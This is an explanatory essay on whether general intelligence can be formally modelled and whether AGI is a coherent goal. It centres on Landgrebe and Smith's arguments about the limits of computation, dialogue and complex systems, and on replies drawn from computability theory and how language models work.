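# Whether general intelligence can be formally modelled, and whether AGI is a coherent research goal

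## The claims in dispute and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do the range of cognitive work that humans can. Researchers disagree about whether such a machine can exist and whether the term is definite enough to describe a research goal. Some critics hold that human intelligence, especially the ability to hold a conversation, cannot be modelled mathematically, so no computer can have it. The main defenders of this view are Jobst Landgrebe, who works on AI in industry, and the philosopher Barry Smith, who set it out in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). Other critics hold that "general intelligence" has no settled meaning, in which case nobody could build AGI or show that it cannot exist. The dispute draws on the theory of computation, which dates from the 1930s, and much of it concerns what counts as a model.

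### Turing machines and the Church-Turing thesis

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine, for studying what calculation by fixed rules can achieve. It has an endless tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol, and a head that reads one square at a time. At any moment the machine is in one of a finite number of states. Its program is a table that gives, for each combination of state and symbol, the symbol to write, the direction to move and the state to enter next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives a very small example. In state 1 the machine writes 0, moves one square to the right and enters state 2; in state 2 it writes 1, moves right and returns to state 1. On a blank tape it prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on without end. A machine with only four working states and a halting state can add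 any two whole numbers.

The definition sets no limit on tape or time, so a function counts as computable even if working it out would take more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. Some arguments against AGI concern what is computable in this theoretical sense, while others concern only what can be computed in practice.

Turing also described a universal machine, which reads a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and carries out that machine's steps. It consists of a memory for instructions and data, and a control mechanism that executes the instructions. Almost every modern digital computer has this basic structure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997).

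The Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church put forward independently, is the claim that a Turing machine can compute any function whose values a person could obtain by an "effective method". Such a method consists of a finite number of exact instructions and reaches its result in a finite number of steps. A person could in principle carry it out with pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity. Some logicians have offered proofs of the thesis. Turing thought no proof was possible, and gave a closely related statement a status "between a theorem and a definition". The main evidence for the thesis is that very different attempts to make the informal idea of an effective method exact, including Church's and Turing's, all led to the same set of functions.

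The Church-Turing thesis is about a human clerk working by rote. It does not imply that a Turing machine can reproduce whatever a brain does, although philosophers have often read it that way. The philosopher Jack Copeland calls this kind of mistake the "Church-Turing fallacy". *The Church-Turing Fallacy*, a blog post on the philosophy of mind, describes it as inferring from the thesis that the mind has a computational explanation.

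That conclusion needs a stronger premise about physics. One candidate is the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis, named after the physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram, which holds that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy. The thesis requires only approximate simulation because physical quantities may vary continuously, while a Turing machine can handle only real numbers whose digits some program can generate. If the thesis is true and a brain is a finite physical system, some program can reproduce a brain's behaviour to any specified accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the truth of the thesis as an open question. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that the ordinary wave equation can lead from computable starting conditions to behaviour that violates the thesis, but nobody knows whether those starting conditions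 are physically possible. Theorists nevertheless use physical versions of the Church-Turing thesis as a working assumption. For example, Wolpert (2024) relied on one in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* to connect computer science with physics.

### Why a limit on computers seems plausible

The idea that a computer can do only what someone has first modelled is older than electronic computers. In *Notes by the Translator* (1843), Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerating the powers of the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In an earlier note she suggested that it might compose elaborate music, but this too depended on people first knowing how to express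 the relations between pitched sounds in a form the engine could operate on.

Turing's own account of programming seems to support Lovelace. Turing (1950) wrote in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that to make a machine mimic a person at some complex operation, "one has to ask him how it is done". The programmer then rewrites the person's explanation as a table of instructions. This works for long division but looks hopeless for conversation, since people who converse well cannot say how they do it.

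Turing accepted part of this worry, namely that no set of rules tells a person what to do in every circumstance. A driver who knows to stop at red and go at green may still face a faulty light that shows both. But Turing distinguished such "rules of conduct", which a person can consciously follow, from "laws of behaviour", the laws of nature as they apply to a human body. A lack of complete rules of conduct does not show that there are no complete laws of behaviour, and Turing knew of no circumstances in which an investigator could say that the search for them had gone on long enough. He gave the example of a small program on the Manchester computer that used 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. The program followed exact and complete laws,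 but an observer had little hope of finding them from outside, so failing to find a model is weak evidence that none exists.

Turing also proposed a way to avoid having to ask people how they do things. Engineers might program something like a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and then educate it. The machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Turing argued that a machine with fixed rules can still learn, because its basic rules of operation stay the same and learning alters only lesser rules with a temporary validity. In a present-day neural network, the training procedure and the arithmetic correspond to the fixed rules, and training changes its adjustable numbers.

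Landgrebe and Smith side with Lovelace. They interpret her as saying that a machine will not develop a counterpart of human intentions, or learn as humans do, until people know how to tell it to. They add that "we can only model what we can describe mathematically". How much this premise rules out depends on who or what has to produce the description.

### Three senses of "formal model"

A formal model of a system is a mathematical description that a computer can run. For example, a computer running a model of an English speaker might have to supply the next word after "The cat sat on the".

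A programmer could write the model by hand. One rule might require a noun or an adjective after "the"; another might restrict the nouns that follow "sat on the" to things that can bear a cat's weight. The programmer has to know the relevant facts about English and cats, and can point to the rule behind every answer. The model fails wherever a speaker does something the rules don't cover, such as making a joke.

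A computer can also learn a model from data. The simplest way is to count how often each word follows a given phrase. Suppose a collection of texts contains "sat on the" 200 times, and the next word is "mat" 80 of those times. The estimated probability of "mat" is then 80/200, or 0.4. Counting doesn't work for longer passages, because most long strings of words never occur twice. Large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, therefore replace the table of counts with a formula containing billions of adjustable numbers. The formula takes all the preceding words that fit into its input and returns a probability for every possible next word. Training adjusts the numbers to make the sum of −log p as small as possible, where p is the probability that the formula gave to each word that actually came next. Giving the right word a probability of 0.4 adds about 0.9 to the sum, and giving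 it 0.01 adds about 4.6. The builders supply the texts, the general shape of the formula and the training procedure, but they don't write rules about particular words or subjects, and they may be unable to explain why the model gave a particular answer.

A simulation would represent what produces the words, the speaker's brain, perhaps neuron by neuron. It would start from the brain's condition at the moment of hearing "the" and calculate forward until the simulated speech muscles moved. Its builders would need to know the mechanism and its starting condition in enough detail, but they would not need a theory of English. An accurate simulation of one speaker could still give an unusual answer because of what that speaker happened to be thinking about.

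Hand-written rules succeed if they state correctly how the language works, a simulation if it follows the language's mechanism, and a learned model if it gives the right outputs with about the right frequency. Turing described the last standard in reply to the objection that the nervous system is continuous and a digital computer is not. He gave the example of a differential analyser, a continuous calculating machine, being asked for the value of π. A digital computer could not predict exactly what the analyser would print, but it could choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities. An interrogator who saw only the typed answers would find it very hard to tell which machine had produced them.

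The premise that computers can do only what people can model depends on what "model" means. If it means hand-written models, the premise is a substantial claim, but learned models are counterexamples because they perform tasks for which nobody has written adequate rules. If learned models count too, the premise is hard to dispute but excludes very little, since any program that did the task would itself be a mathematical description of how to do it. If "model" means simulation, the strength of the premise depends on the open questions about physics and on whether anyone could measure a brain well enough. Landgrebe and Smith distinguish written from learned models and argue separately that neither kind can master human dialogue. Their case against learned models matters most for current AI, and it rests on the claim that conversation varies too much for any body of training data to cover.

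### The term "AGI"

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could take over in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. The paper had little to do with the term's later spread. Ben Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he and fellow AI researcher Cassio Pennachin were looking for a book title in about 2002. They had been using "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. Shane Legg, a former employee of Goertzel's, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", and Goertzel adopted it without great enthusiasm. He learned of Gubrud's earlier use only some years later.

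Most later definitions keep the comparison with humans but differ in the details. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by whether the system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by whether the tasks include anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do. This gives eight possible meanings, and a system could qualify under one but not another.

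This now has practical consequences. At the end of 2026, the strongest AI systems converse fluently on a very wide range of subjects, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have proved mathematical statements that had been open for decades. Some researchers have already declared that AGI has arrived. Others disagree, often because they define AGI differently.

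### Impossible, intractable or incoherent

Sceptics about AGI make at least three different claims, and evidence against one of them may leave the others untouched.

To call AGI impossible is to say that no machine could have it, whatever its memory and speed. A single working example would refute this. A less capable machine could refute Landgrebe and Smith's argument, because they hold that AGI requires human-level dialogue and that no machine can achieve it. By their standard, the machine must converse about an open-ended variety of topics without its human partner having to make special allowances for it. A machine that did so would refute their argument even if it lacked other abilities that AGI requires. A theoretical result could also refute the claim that AGI is impossible. If the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis were established, and it applied to brains, then a program that behaves as a brain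 does would be possible in principle, however hard it was to find.

Impossibility claims also vary in strength. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that there "can be no AGI", but elsewhere in the paper they say that modelling the relevant human characteristics is out of reach "given our current mathematics". Under the weaker claim, new mathematics might change the answer. In *Does fermion doubling make the universe not a computer?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson insists on a similar distinction in physics, between whether known methods can simulate known physics and whether a Turing machine could simulate any physical process. He holds that a part of physics should not be called noncomputable merely because the first method for simulating it failed.

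An intractable problem can be solved in principle, but the resources needed grow too fast with the size of the problem to be available. Suppose a method needs 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n. At size 10, it takes 1,024 steps. At size 100, a computer performing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years. Someone could refute the claim that AGI is intractable by building AGI with available resources or by finding a method whose resource needs grow slowly enough, but not by proving that AGI is possible in principle.

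Whether AGI is feasible depends largely on how general the machine has to be. Goldfeder and colleagues call generality intractable because a finite supply of energy, spread over an unlimited number of tasks, leaves almost nothing for each. By generality they mean competence at everything computable. They argue that humans also fall far short of this, since finite memory, time and attention limit people to a tiny part of all possible problems. Their argument therefore gives no reason to think that a machine with the full human range is out of reach, and such a machine would not refute it.

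Critics who call AGI incoherent are objecting to the concept, not to machines. Some say the concept contradicts itself. Goldfeder and colleagues, for example, object that definitions based on human abilities call "general" something that is specialised. Others say the concept is merely unsettled. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, writes that AGI "lacks a single shared and stable referent". The paper tests this on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, a definition based on performance supported the claim, and three other families of definition did not. An economic definition could not be applied without data on how far AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring, and nobody else has yet repeated it, but the conflict between definitions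 does not depend on exact scores.

Building more capable systems cannot by itself refute the charge that AGI is incoherent, because people using different definitions might still disagree about whether a system qualifies. Refuting the charge would require a definition that is free of contradiction, leads different assessors to the same conclusion about the same system, and still captures what people wanted to know when they asked about AGI. A definition that met only the first two conditions would be easy to write but would settle little.

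Nobody can consistently hold that AGI is both meaningless and provably impossible, because an impossibility proof needs a definite concept. Landgrebe and Smith avoid this problem by taking human intelligence as their reference point and dialogue as a necessary condition. One can also reject the concept of AGI and still have high expectations of AI. Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning systems that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also do tasks that humans cannot.

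## The argument that human dialogue cannot be modelled

Landgrebe and Smith try to show that AGI is impossible by finding one ability that it requires and that no computer can have. They choose conversation, and their 2019 argument has four steps:

1. A machine with AGI must be able to master human dialogue in its full generality.
2. A computer can do only what some mathematical model describes, whether a person wrote the model or a program derived it from data.
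3. No mathematical model of either kind can capture human dialogue in its full generality.
4. Therefore no computer can have AGI.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. The premise about computers rules out very little once learned models count as models. The argument therefore depends on whether AGI requires dialogue and whether any model can capture dialogue.

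### Dialogue as a necessary condition

AI researchers had often treated convincing conversation as sufficient for AGI. Landgrebe and Smith argue that it is also necessary, because people express their intellect mainly through language and many uses of AGI would involve talking to people. For example, a robot police officer at a traffic accident would have to understand the situation and speak in a way that suited the particular people in distress, since a prepared greeting and a request for a driving licence would not usually be enough.

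Landgrebe and Smith set four criteria for a machine that converses as people do. Its human partner must be able to pursue any aim, in a conversation of any length, without the special effort that people make with machines. The machine must take part as a person would, not only react to prompts. The conversation must be spoken. The machine must also see its partner, because gestures and facial expressions can change what an utterance means. Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to fail the first criterion by requiring special effort, since a machine has no "identity", their word for the pattern of habits, abilities and intentions that a person builds up over a lifetime. Engineers would have to supply a biography, like an undercover agent's cover story.

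Landgrebe and Smith offer these criteria as strong evidence that a machine meeting all four has AGI, but their argument depends on abilities that any machine with AGI must have. Blind people converse without seeing their partners and deaf people converse in sign language, so neither sight nor speech is necessary for general intelligence. The ability to converse freely is a more plausible requirement, because people's cognitive work includes teaching, negotiating and questioning patients. Landgrebe and Smith also ask for the whole spectrum of human reactions, including misunderstandings and drunken slurring. It is less clear that AGI requires all of this, since a machine could do a great deal of human work without misunderstanding people or slurring its words.

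### Why conversation varies so much

The meaning of an utterance depends on more than its words. "Let's go downtown", said in Berlin, could refer to either of two districts. "After Paris we need to get to Abbeville before nightfall" refers to towns in France if the speakers are British tourists on their way to Normandy, and to towns in Texas and Louisiana if they are truck drivers from Oklahoma. People also leave much of what they mean unsaid, because spelling it out would be slow and dull. The linguist Jef Verschueren tried to make the question "Go anywhere today?" fully explicit and could not do it in fifteen lines. A facial expression can make condolences seem cynical. A pause may mean that the conversation is over, that the other person wants a break, or that the two are in a battle of wills.

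Understanding can also require knowledge of the world. Landgrebe and Smith give the example "The salmon caught the smelt because it was quick", followed by "But the otter caught it because it was slow". On their reading, the salmon is both the quick animal and the slow one, fast enough to catch a smelt but too slow to escape an otter. A reader who knows nothing about how these animals hunt cannot tell why the writer used "but". Even this knowledge may not remove all doubt, as Landgrebe and Smith concede in a footnote that the slow animal could perhaps be the smelt.

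In a longer exchange, the speakers' aims change as they talk, and earlier remarks can suddenly become relevant again. Landgrebe and Smith imagine a conversation in which Jack has to interpret something Mary says in round 7 in the light of a remark from round 3. This reminds him of an experience that Mary knows nothing about, and he replies with a remark about it. His reply makes sense to him, but Mary could not have expected it. Landgrebe and Smith call such utterances "erratic" and hold that no formula can relate them to what came before.

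From this variety Landgrebe and Smith derive three obstacles:

- Dialogue does not satisfy the assumptions of any available type of mathematical model.
- There can never be enough training data, because almost every combination of words, tone, gesture, setting and history is a rare event.
- The data omit an essential part of the process, since a recording contains what people said but not how they interpreted each other.

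### The models they reject

According to Landgrebe and Smith, explicit mathematics can describe a process that unfolds over time only with differential equations, stochastic process models, or a combination of the two.

A differential equation relates how fast something changes to the present values of the relevant quantities. The heat equation, for example, describes how heat spreads from a source. Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can write such equations for dialogue, because dialogue has too many variables and they depend on each other in too many ways. Biologists use differential equations successfully, but Landgrebe and Smith argue that they do so only by artificially limiting the number of variables, as in laboratory studies of population growth.

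Stochastic process models describe quantities that change partly at random. Landgrebe and Smith concentrate on Brownian motion, which financial analysts use to model prices. It has three conditions:

- Each change is independent of everything that happened earlier.
- The statistics of the changes stay the same over time. (The paper applies this condition to the values themselves, but they cannot satisfy it, because their variance grows.)
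- The value at time t follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and variance t.

Dialogue meets none of these conditions, but this rules out very few models. Landgrebe and Smith are wrong to call Brownian motion and related processes the most expressive family of stochastic models, since many stochastic models allow each step to depend on earlier ones.

A hidden Markov model assumes that an unobserved state changes from step to step and produces the events that an observer records. In a conversation, the hidden states would be the speakers' mental states and the events would be their utterances. The model requires that the next state depend only on the present one (the Markov property) and that the probabilities of moving between states stay constant. Landgrebe and Smith argue that dialogue violates both requirements. In their example, what happens in round 7 of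 a conversation depends on round 3.

Landgrebe and Smith treat neural networks as stochastic models that an optimisation procedure generates automatically. Recurrent networks process a sequence one item at a time, carrying forward a set of numbers that summarises the earlier items. They accept that these networks work for translation and for forecasting road traffic, solar power and electricity use. These forecasts involve a few quantities with repeating patterns and long historical records. They argue that dialogue has none of these advantages and is as varied as everything people have ever done.

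Generative adversarial networks pair a network that produces examples with another that judges them. Landgrebe and Smith argue that, for dialogue, the judging network would first have to learn to tell meaningful utterances from meaningless ones, and that no collection of examples could cover every context in which an utterance might have a meaning. This overstates what the method needs, because the judging network learns to distinguish real examples from generated ones. It requires real conversations, but nobody has to label them as meaningful.

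Reinforcement learning adjusts a program to raise its score. It works for Go because a computer can play and score millions of games against itself. Conversation has no winner, and Landgrebe and Smith see no other score that a machine could assign automatically. The makers of Microsoft's chatbot XiaoIce tried to maximise the number of turns per session, which is a poor measure of a good conversation. Other researchers rewarded replies that avoided stock phrases, did not repeat earlier ones and were consistent in the short term, with results that Landgrebe and Smith call "appalling". Their objection is sound for scores based on fixed rules. But a program can also learn how to score replies from people's judgements of which of two replies is better, and the developers of later chatbots used this method.

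The last system in the survey is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Landgrebe and Smith report that it performed well at some basic tasks but got only 4.1% of answers right in question answering, which they describe as the only dialogue-related task in its tests. The figure is correct, but it comes from a test of factual knowledge. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-2 questions such as which US state has the largest land area, gave it nothing to consult, and counted only exact matches as correct. One of the researchers tried 100 of the questions under the same conditions and got 14 right, or 17 on a generous count.

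Radford and colleagues also ran a test much closer to dialogue, using conversations about a document in which a question such as "Why?" makes sense only in the light of earlier ones. GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 for the overlap between the words of its answers and those of the correct ones; humans score 89. It equalled or beat three of four comparison systems that had trained on more than 127,000 questions and answers collected for the purpose, although GPT-2 had trained on none of them. It often relied on crude shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the document. In another test, GPT-2 resolved 70.7% of 273 ambiguities of the salmon-and-otter kind, where guessing would give about 50%. These scores are far from mastery of dialogue, but they show that a model could make some use of earlier turns and of knowledge about the world without a library of contexts, which Landgrebe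 and Smith had thought both necessary and impossible to prepare.

### Whether dialogue breaks the Markov property

The Markov objection is the most exact mathematical claim in the 2019 paper. If Xₙ is the state of a process at step n, the Markov property requires that

P(Xₙ₊₁ | Xₙ, Xₙ₋₁, …, X₁) = P(Xₙ₊₁ | Xₙ).

In words, once the present state is known, knowing earlier states does not improve a prediction of the next state. Whether a process has this property depends on what the state includes.

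In a hypothetical conversation, the only utterances are A and B, and each turn repeats the one three turns earlier. If the conversation opens with A, A, B, it continues A, A, B, A, A, B. If all eight possible three-turn openings are equally likely, someone who predicts the next turn from the last one alone will be right 50% of the time, because the last turn carries no information about the one that the next turn will repeat. The conversation therefore breaks the Markov property when its states are single utterances.

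If the state is instead the last three utterances, there are 2³ = 8 states, and each determines the next utterance. After A, A, B the next utterance must be A, which makes the new state A, B, A. Predictions are now right 100% of the time and the Markov property holds, although the conversation has not changed.

If the state in round 7 includes the conversation so far, it includes round 3, which answers that part of the Mary-and-Jack example. A similar reply applies to the complaint that probabilities change during a conversation. A blunt answer becomes more likely after a quarrel, but if the state includes the quarrel, the rule relating states to answers can stay the same. The rule does change if people or their circumstances change in ways the state leaves out. Landgrebe and Smith later made this problem, which they call non-ergodicity, central to their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule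 the World*.

Enlarging the state has a limit. The usual definition of the Markov property assumes a fixed set of states, but a complete history grows with every utterance. A practical model has to cut the history off somewhere, and a long enough conversation will exceed any cut-off. This is a problem only when a good reply depends on something the model has dropped, and human speakers forget things too.

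Landgrebe and Smith also compare utterances to radioactive decay, treating both as purely random events unrelated to earlier events. The comparison conflicts with their own example, in which Jack's reply depends on two earlier remarks. It also undermines the Markov objection, because radioactive decay is a textbook Markov process. An atom's chance of decaying in the next minute does not depend on how long the atom has existed. If utterances were purely random, a machine could imitate them by drawing at random, and people could not understand each other.

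### How a language model uses the history

Including the history makes the number of states enormous. Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a history of 1,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, possible histories. No computer could store a table with a row for each of them, and no collection of texts could fill it. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) compare the roughly 10⁹⁶³² entries such a table would need for GPT-3 with the roughly 5 × 10¹¹ tokens in its training data.

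The Markov objection fits older language models well, since they kept the table and shortened the history. An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it, which the university lecture *N-gram Language Models* (2026) presents as a Markov assumption about language. With only two words of history, the generated text is coherent for no more than a phrase or so. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give an example from such a model, trained on Jane Austen's prose, that begins "'You are uniformly charming!' cried he, with a smile of associating".

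Instead of a table, a large language model uses a formula, which first turns each token in the history into a list of numbers. An operation called attention then gives each position a weighted mixture of the lists at that position and the earlier ones. The weights depend on both the tokens and their positions, so a token 600 places back can count for more than the latest one. After further arithmetic, the next layer of the network repeats the process on the new lists. The model uses the list at the final position to calculate a probability for every possible next token.

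The formula uses the same adjustable numbers for every history. GPT-2 therefore needed only about 1.5 billion of them, even though about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ full-length histories are possible with its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and its limit of 1,024 tokens of history. Because all histories share these numbers, training on one conversation also changes the predictions for similar conversations that are not in the training data.

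The toy conversation shows why a huge number of states need not require a huge formula. Suppose the speakers could choose among 50,000 utterances but still repeated the one from three turns earlier. A table for this rule would need 50,000³ rows, or 125 trillion. A formula that puts all the weight on the position three turns back would handle every row, including sequences that had never occurred.

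Attention can also exploit a pattern when nobody has built the rule in. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) describes a network that gives most weight to any position whose preceding k tokens match the last k tokens of the history. Suppose k is 3 and the conversation so far is A, A, B, A, A, B, A, A. The last three utterances, B, A, A, also occurred earlier and were followed by B, so the network correctly predicts B. The paper proves that two layers are enough to do this for any k.

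Tests indicate that training finds some long-range connections, though a proof that a suitable network exists does not guarantee this. Radford and colleagues gave GPT-2 passages whose final word people can guess only with at least 50 tokens of context. It got 53% of the words right, compared with 19% for earlier language models. Zekri and colleagues prove that any language model with a fixed vocabulary and a fixed limit on its input, such as GPT-2, is equivalent to a Markov chain whose states are the possible histories. A Markov process can therefore produce a reply that depends on a remark from hundreds of words earlier.

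Landgrebe and Smith are right that training data can never cover every combination of circumstances. How much this matters depends on whether conversations have enough in common for a formula learned from some to work on others. The toy rule shows that this can't be determined from the number of possible histories. It has to be tested by measuring how learned models perform in conversations unlike those in their training data.

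### What a transcript leaves out

A state that contains the whole transcript still does not contain Jack's private experience. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, apply this objection to the models behind ChatGPT. They accept that these models calculate the probability of the next symbol from the sequence so far. But they argue that a sentence loses its direct connection to the speaker's intentions once it is written down, leaving only a trace in how the symbols fit together. They hold that human readers can recover the meaning by interpreting the text, while a model captures only patterns among symbols.

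This objection is stronger if the machine has to predict Jack's actual reply, since it would need information about Jack that Mary does not have either. It would only need to give a reply that Mary found coherent to take Jack's place in the conversation. Landgrebe and Smith set this easier standard in their 2019 paper, where they measure a dialogue model's accuracy by how often its output matches human expectations.

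Taking Mary's place is harder, because the machine would have to make sense of a reply that nothing in the transcript explains. But Mary cannot observe Jack's experience either, and has to rely on clues and knowledge of what people are like. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that people get such knowledge by living, and that they interpret others through their own intentions, which machines lack. That may be how people acquire the ability, but it rules out machines only if the knowledge leaves too little trace in what people say and do for a machine to learn it. An interpretation that affects the rest of a conversation leaves some evidence there, for example when a speaker goes back to correct a misunderstanding. How much a model can learn from such evidence is an empirical question. GPT-2 was trained only on text, so its results have no bearing on tone of voice or gesture.

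### Whether the list of models is complete

Even if Landgrebe and Smith were right about every model they examine, their survey would show that dialogue cannot be modelled only if their list were complete. In a footnote, they claim it is complete only for the mathematics and physics of the time. Their conclusion allows that someone may one day propose a suitable type of model. They also allow that beings with real intentions, made of quite different material from humans, could evolve to hold convincing conversations. The survey can therefore support their claim about current mathematics, but not their claim that there can be no AGI. Turing's point about unfinished searches for laws of behaviour also applies here.

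A model does exist for typed conversations up to some maximum length, because the number of possible transcripts is finite and a finite table could pair each one with a suitable reply. A Turing machine could use this table, since its tape has no limit. The argument also covers digital sound and video of limited length and resolution. Nobody could build such a table or would know how to fill it in, but those are practical obstacles. Mathematics alone therefore does not rule out a program that converses well, though Landgrebe and Smith can still argue that nobody will ever obtain one.

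Landgrebe and Smith have since moved towards this position. In 1989 George Cybenko, and independently Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that a neural network with a single layer between input and output can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region as accurately as required, if the network is large enough. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) accept that "representational capacity is not the bottleneck". They reply that the theorem does not show whether training on finite data will find the right network, and that it presupposes a fixed function, whereas people and their surroundings keep changing. They also explain that they consider a complex system's behaviour computable once someone has the right model, but think that nobody can obtain that model.

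This reply makes the 2019 survey much less important, because a network that can represent the required function does not need a new type of mathematics. The dispute is now about learning, and about whether past conversations are a reliable enough guide to future ones.

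## The argument from complex systems and open-ended situations

Whether the past is a reliable guide to the future matters beyond conversation. In *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (2021), Landgrebe and Smith extended their claim to any machine that has to act in the open world. They then made a general case against AGI in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). The publisher says the core argument "remains the same" in the second edition (2025).

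### The master argument

Landgrebe and Smith define an AGI as an AI that is at least as intelligent as humans, or that copes with the problems of the human world about as well as they do. They hold that engineers could build one only by writing software that emulates the human neurocognitive system, the system of brain and nerves that produces human thought and behaviour. To emulate a system's behaviour, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts it. Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can build such a model of a complex system, and that AGI is therefore impossible because the neurocognitive system is complex. Critics dispute whether a machine has to emulate the brain at all, but Landgrebe and Smith use the central chapters of their book to defend the premise about complex systems.

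If that premise is true, it also rules out much less capable machines. Landgrebe and Smith write that engineers will never match the general cognitive performance of a crow. In the 2021 paper they extend the claim to ants, using the roboticist Rodney Brooks's standard that a machine must move around in changing surroundings and sense them well enough to survive and reproduce. They leave open in that paper that a fundamental transformation of mathematics and physics might one day make this possible, but in the book they say "not ever".

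They mainly use "impossible" to mean mathematically impossible, in the way that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the program will eventually stop. They distinguish this from what current technology cannot do and from what the laws of physics forbid. They cite Edward Purcell's "scallop theorem" as an example of physical impossibility, and take it to show that nothing can swim through a very viscous fluid. The theorem applies only to swimmers whose stroke looks the same in reverse, like the opening and closing of a scallop's shell. Bacteria swim under these conditions by rotating corkscrew-shaped tails. An impossibility result holds only under certain conditions, so those of the result about complex systems need the same scrutiny.

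The book supports that result with a long survey and a short deductive argument. The argument is that every program combines simple computable functions, so it can only model a system as regular as the computer that runs it. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, objects that this confuses a model with the thing it represents. A flat map can represent a mountain, and a program that follows simple rules can represent a hurricane.

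Landgrebe and Smith survey methods from neural networks to evolutionary models and find that each fails to capture complex systems. Like the survey in the 2019 paper on dialogue, this one cannot exclude a method that nobody has thought of yet. They reply that a breakthrough in modelling is as unlikely as a perpetual motion machine. They argue that it would take discoveries more far-reaching than the differential calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having concluded that such an advance will never be possible. But physicists reject perpetual motion because it would break well-established laws about energy. No established law sets a comparable limit on models of complex systems in general, although some of these systems cannot be forecast far ahead.

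### Logic systems and complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith use "logic system" to mean a system whose behaviour can be captured by explicit equations. In their 2021 paper, they say such a system has a fixed set of variables that describes all its possible states, behaves ergodically (a statistical property illustrated by the gamble below), and works in much the same way whatever its surroundings. A car is a logic system because it runs in the same way on any suitable terrain. The solar system is also one, if only gravity matters, because moving it a few light weeks towards Alpha Centauri would leave the planets' orbits unchanged. Landgrebe and Smith also count every neural network as a logic system, however large, because it is an algorithm running on a computer.

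Complex systems differ from logic systems in seven ways. The explanations in this table follow Simon's *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* (2023). The examples of the child, the playground and the housefly come from the 2021 paper, and the double pendulum comes from a reader's essay about the book, Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023).

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary character | The system gains and loses elements, and its elements can start to behave in new ways | A child learns to walk |
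| Element-dependent interactions | Different kinds of element play different roles | In a cell, an enzyme called a kinase moves a phosphate group from the molecule ATP to a protein |
| Force overlay | Several basic physical forces act together | Gravity holds the Sun together, nuclear forces drive its fusion reactions, and electromagnetism carries the energy away as light |
| Non-ergodicity | Averages over the system's possible states do not predict the path it will take | Children in a playground form patterns that can change at any moment, for any number of reasons |
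| Drivenness | A supply of energy keeps the system from settling into equilibrium | Sunlight keeps the atmosphere moving |
| Context-dependence | The surroundings change the system's elements or how they interact | A housefly behaves erratically when it is caught behind a window |
| Chaos | Tiny differences at the start lead to large differences later | A double pendulum, with one pendulum hanging from another, soon swings unpredictably |

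Most of these properties make a system harder to model without making it impossible. Engineers routinely design refrigerators, which are driven systems. Physicists can write down the exact equations of a double pendulum, although they cannot forecast its swings for long. Landgrebe and Smith would say that living things are different because they have all seven properties at once, but someone still has to show that the combination makes modelling impossible. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, thinks the book comes close to defining complex systems as those that nobody can predict, which would not be enough to show this.

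Landgrebe and Smith demand a model that is both "adequate" and "synoptic". According to the definitions Simon quotes from the book, a model is adequate if it meets all the requirements its builders set. It may contain errors, as long as it still meets those requirements. A model is synoptic if engineers can use it to build the system or emulate its behaviour. A weather forecast is not synoptic, because it is what Landgrebe and Smith call a "partial emulation" of the weather, but it may still be good enough for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

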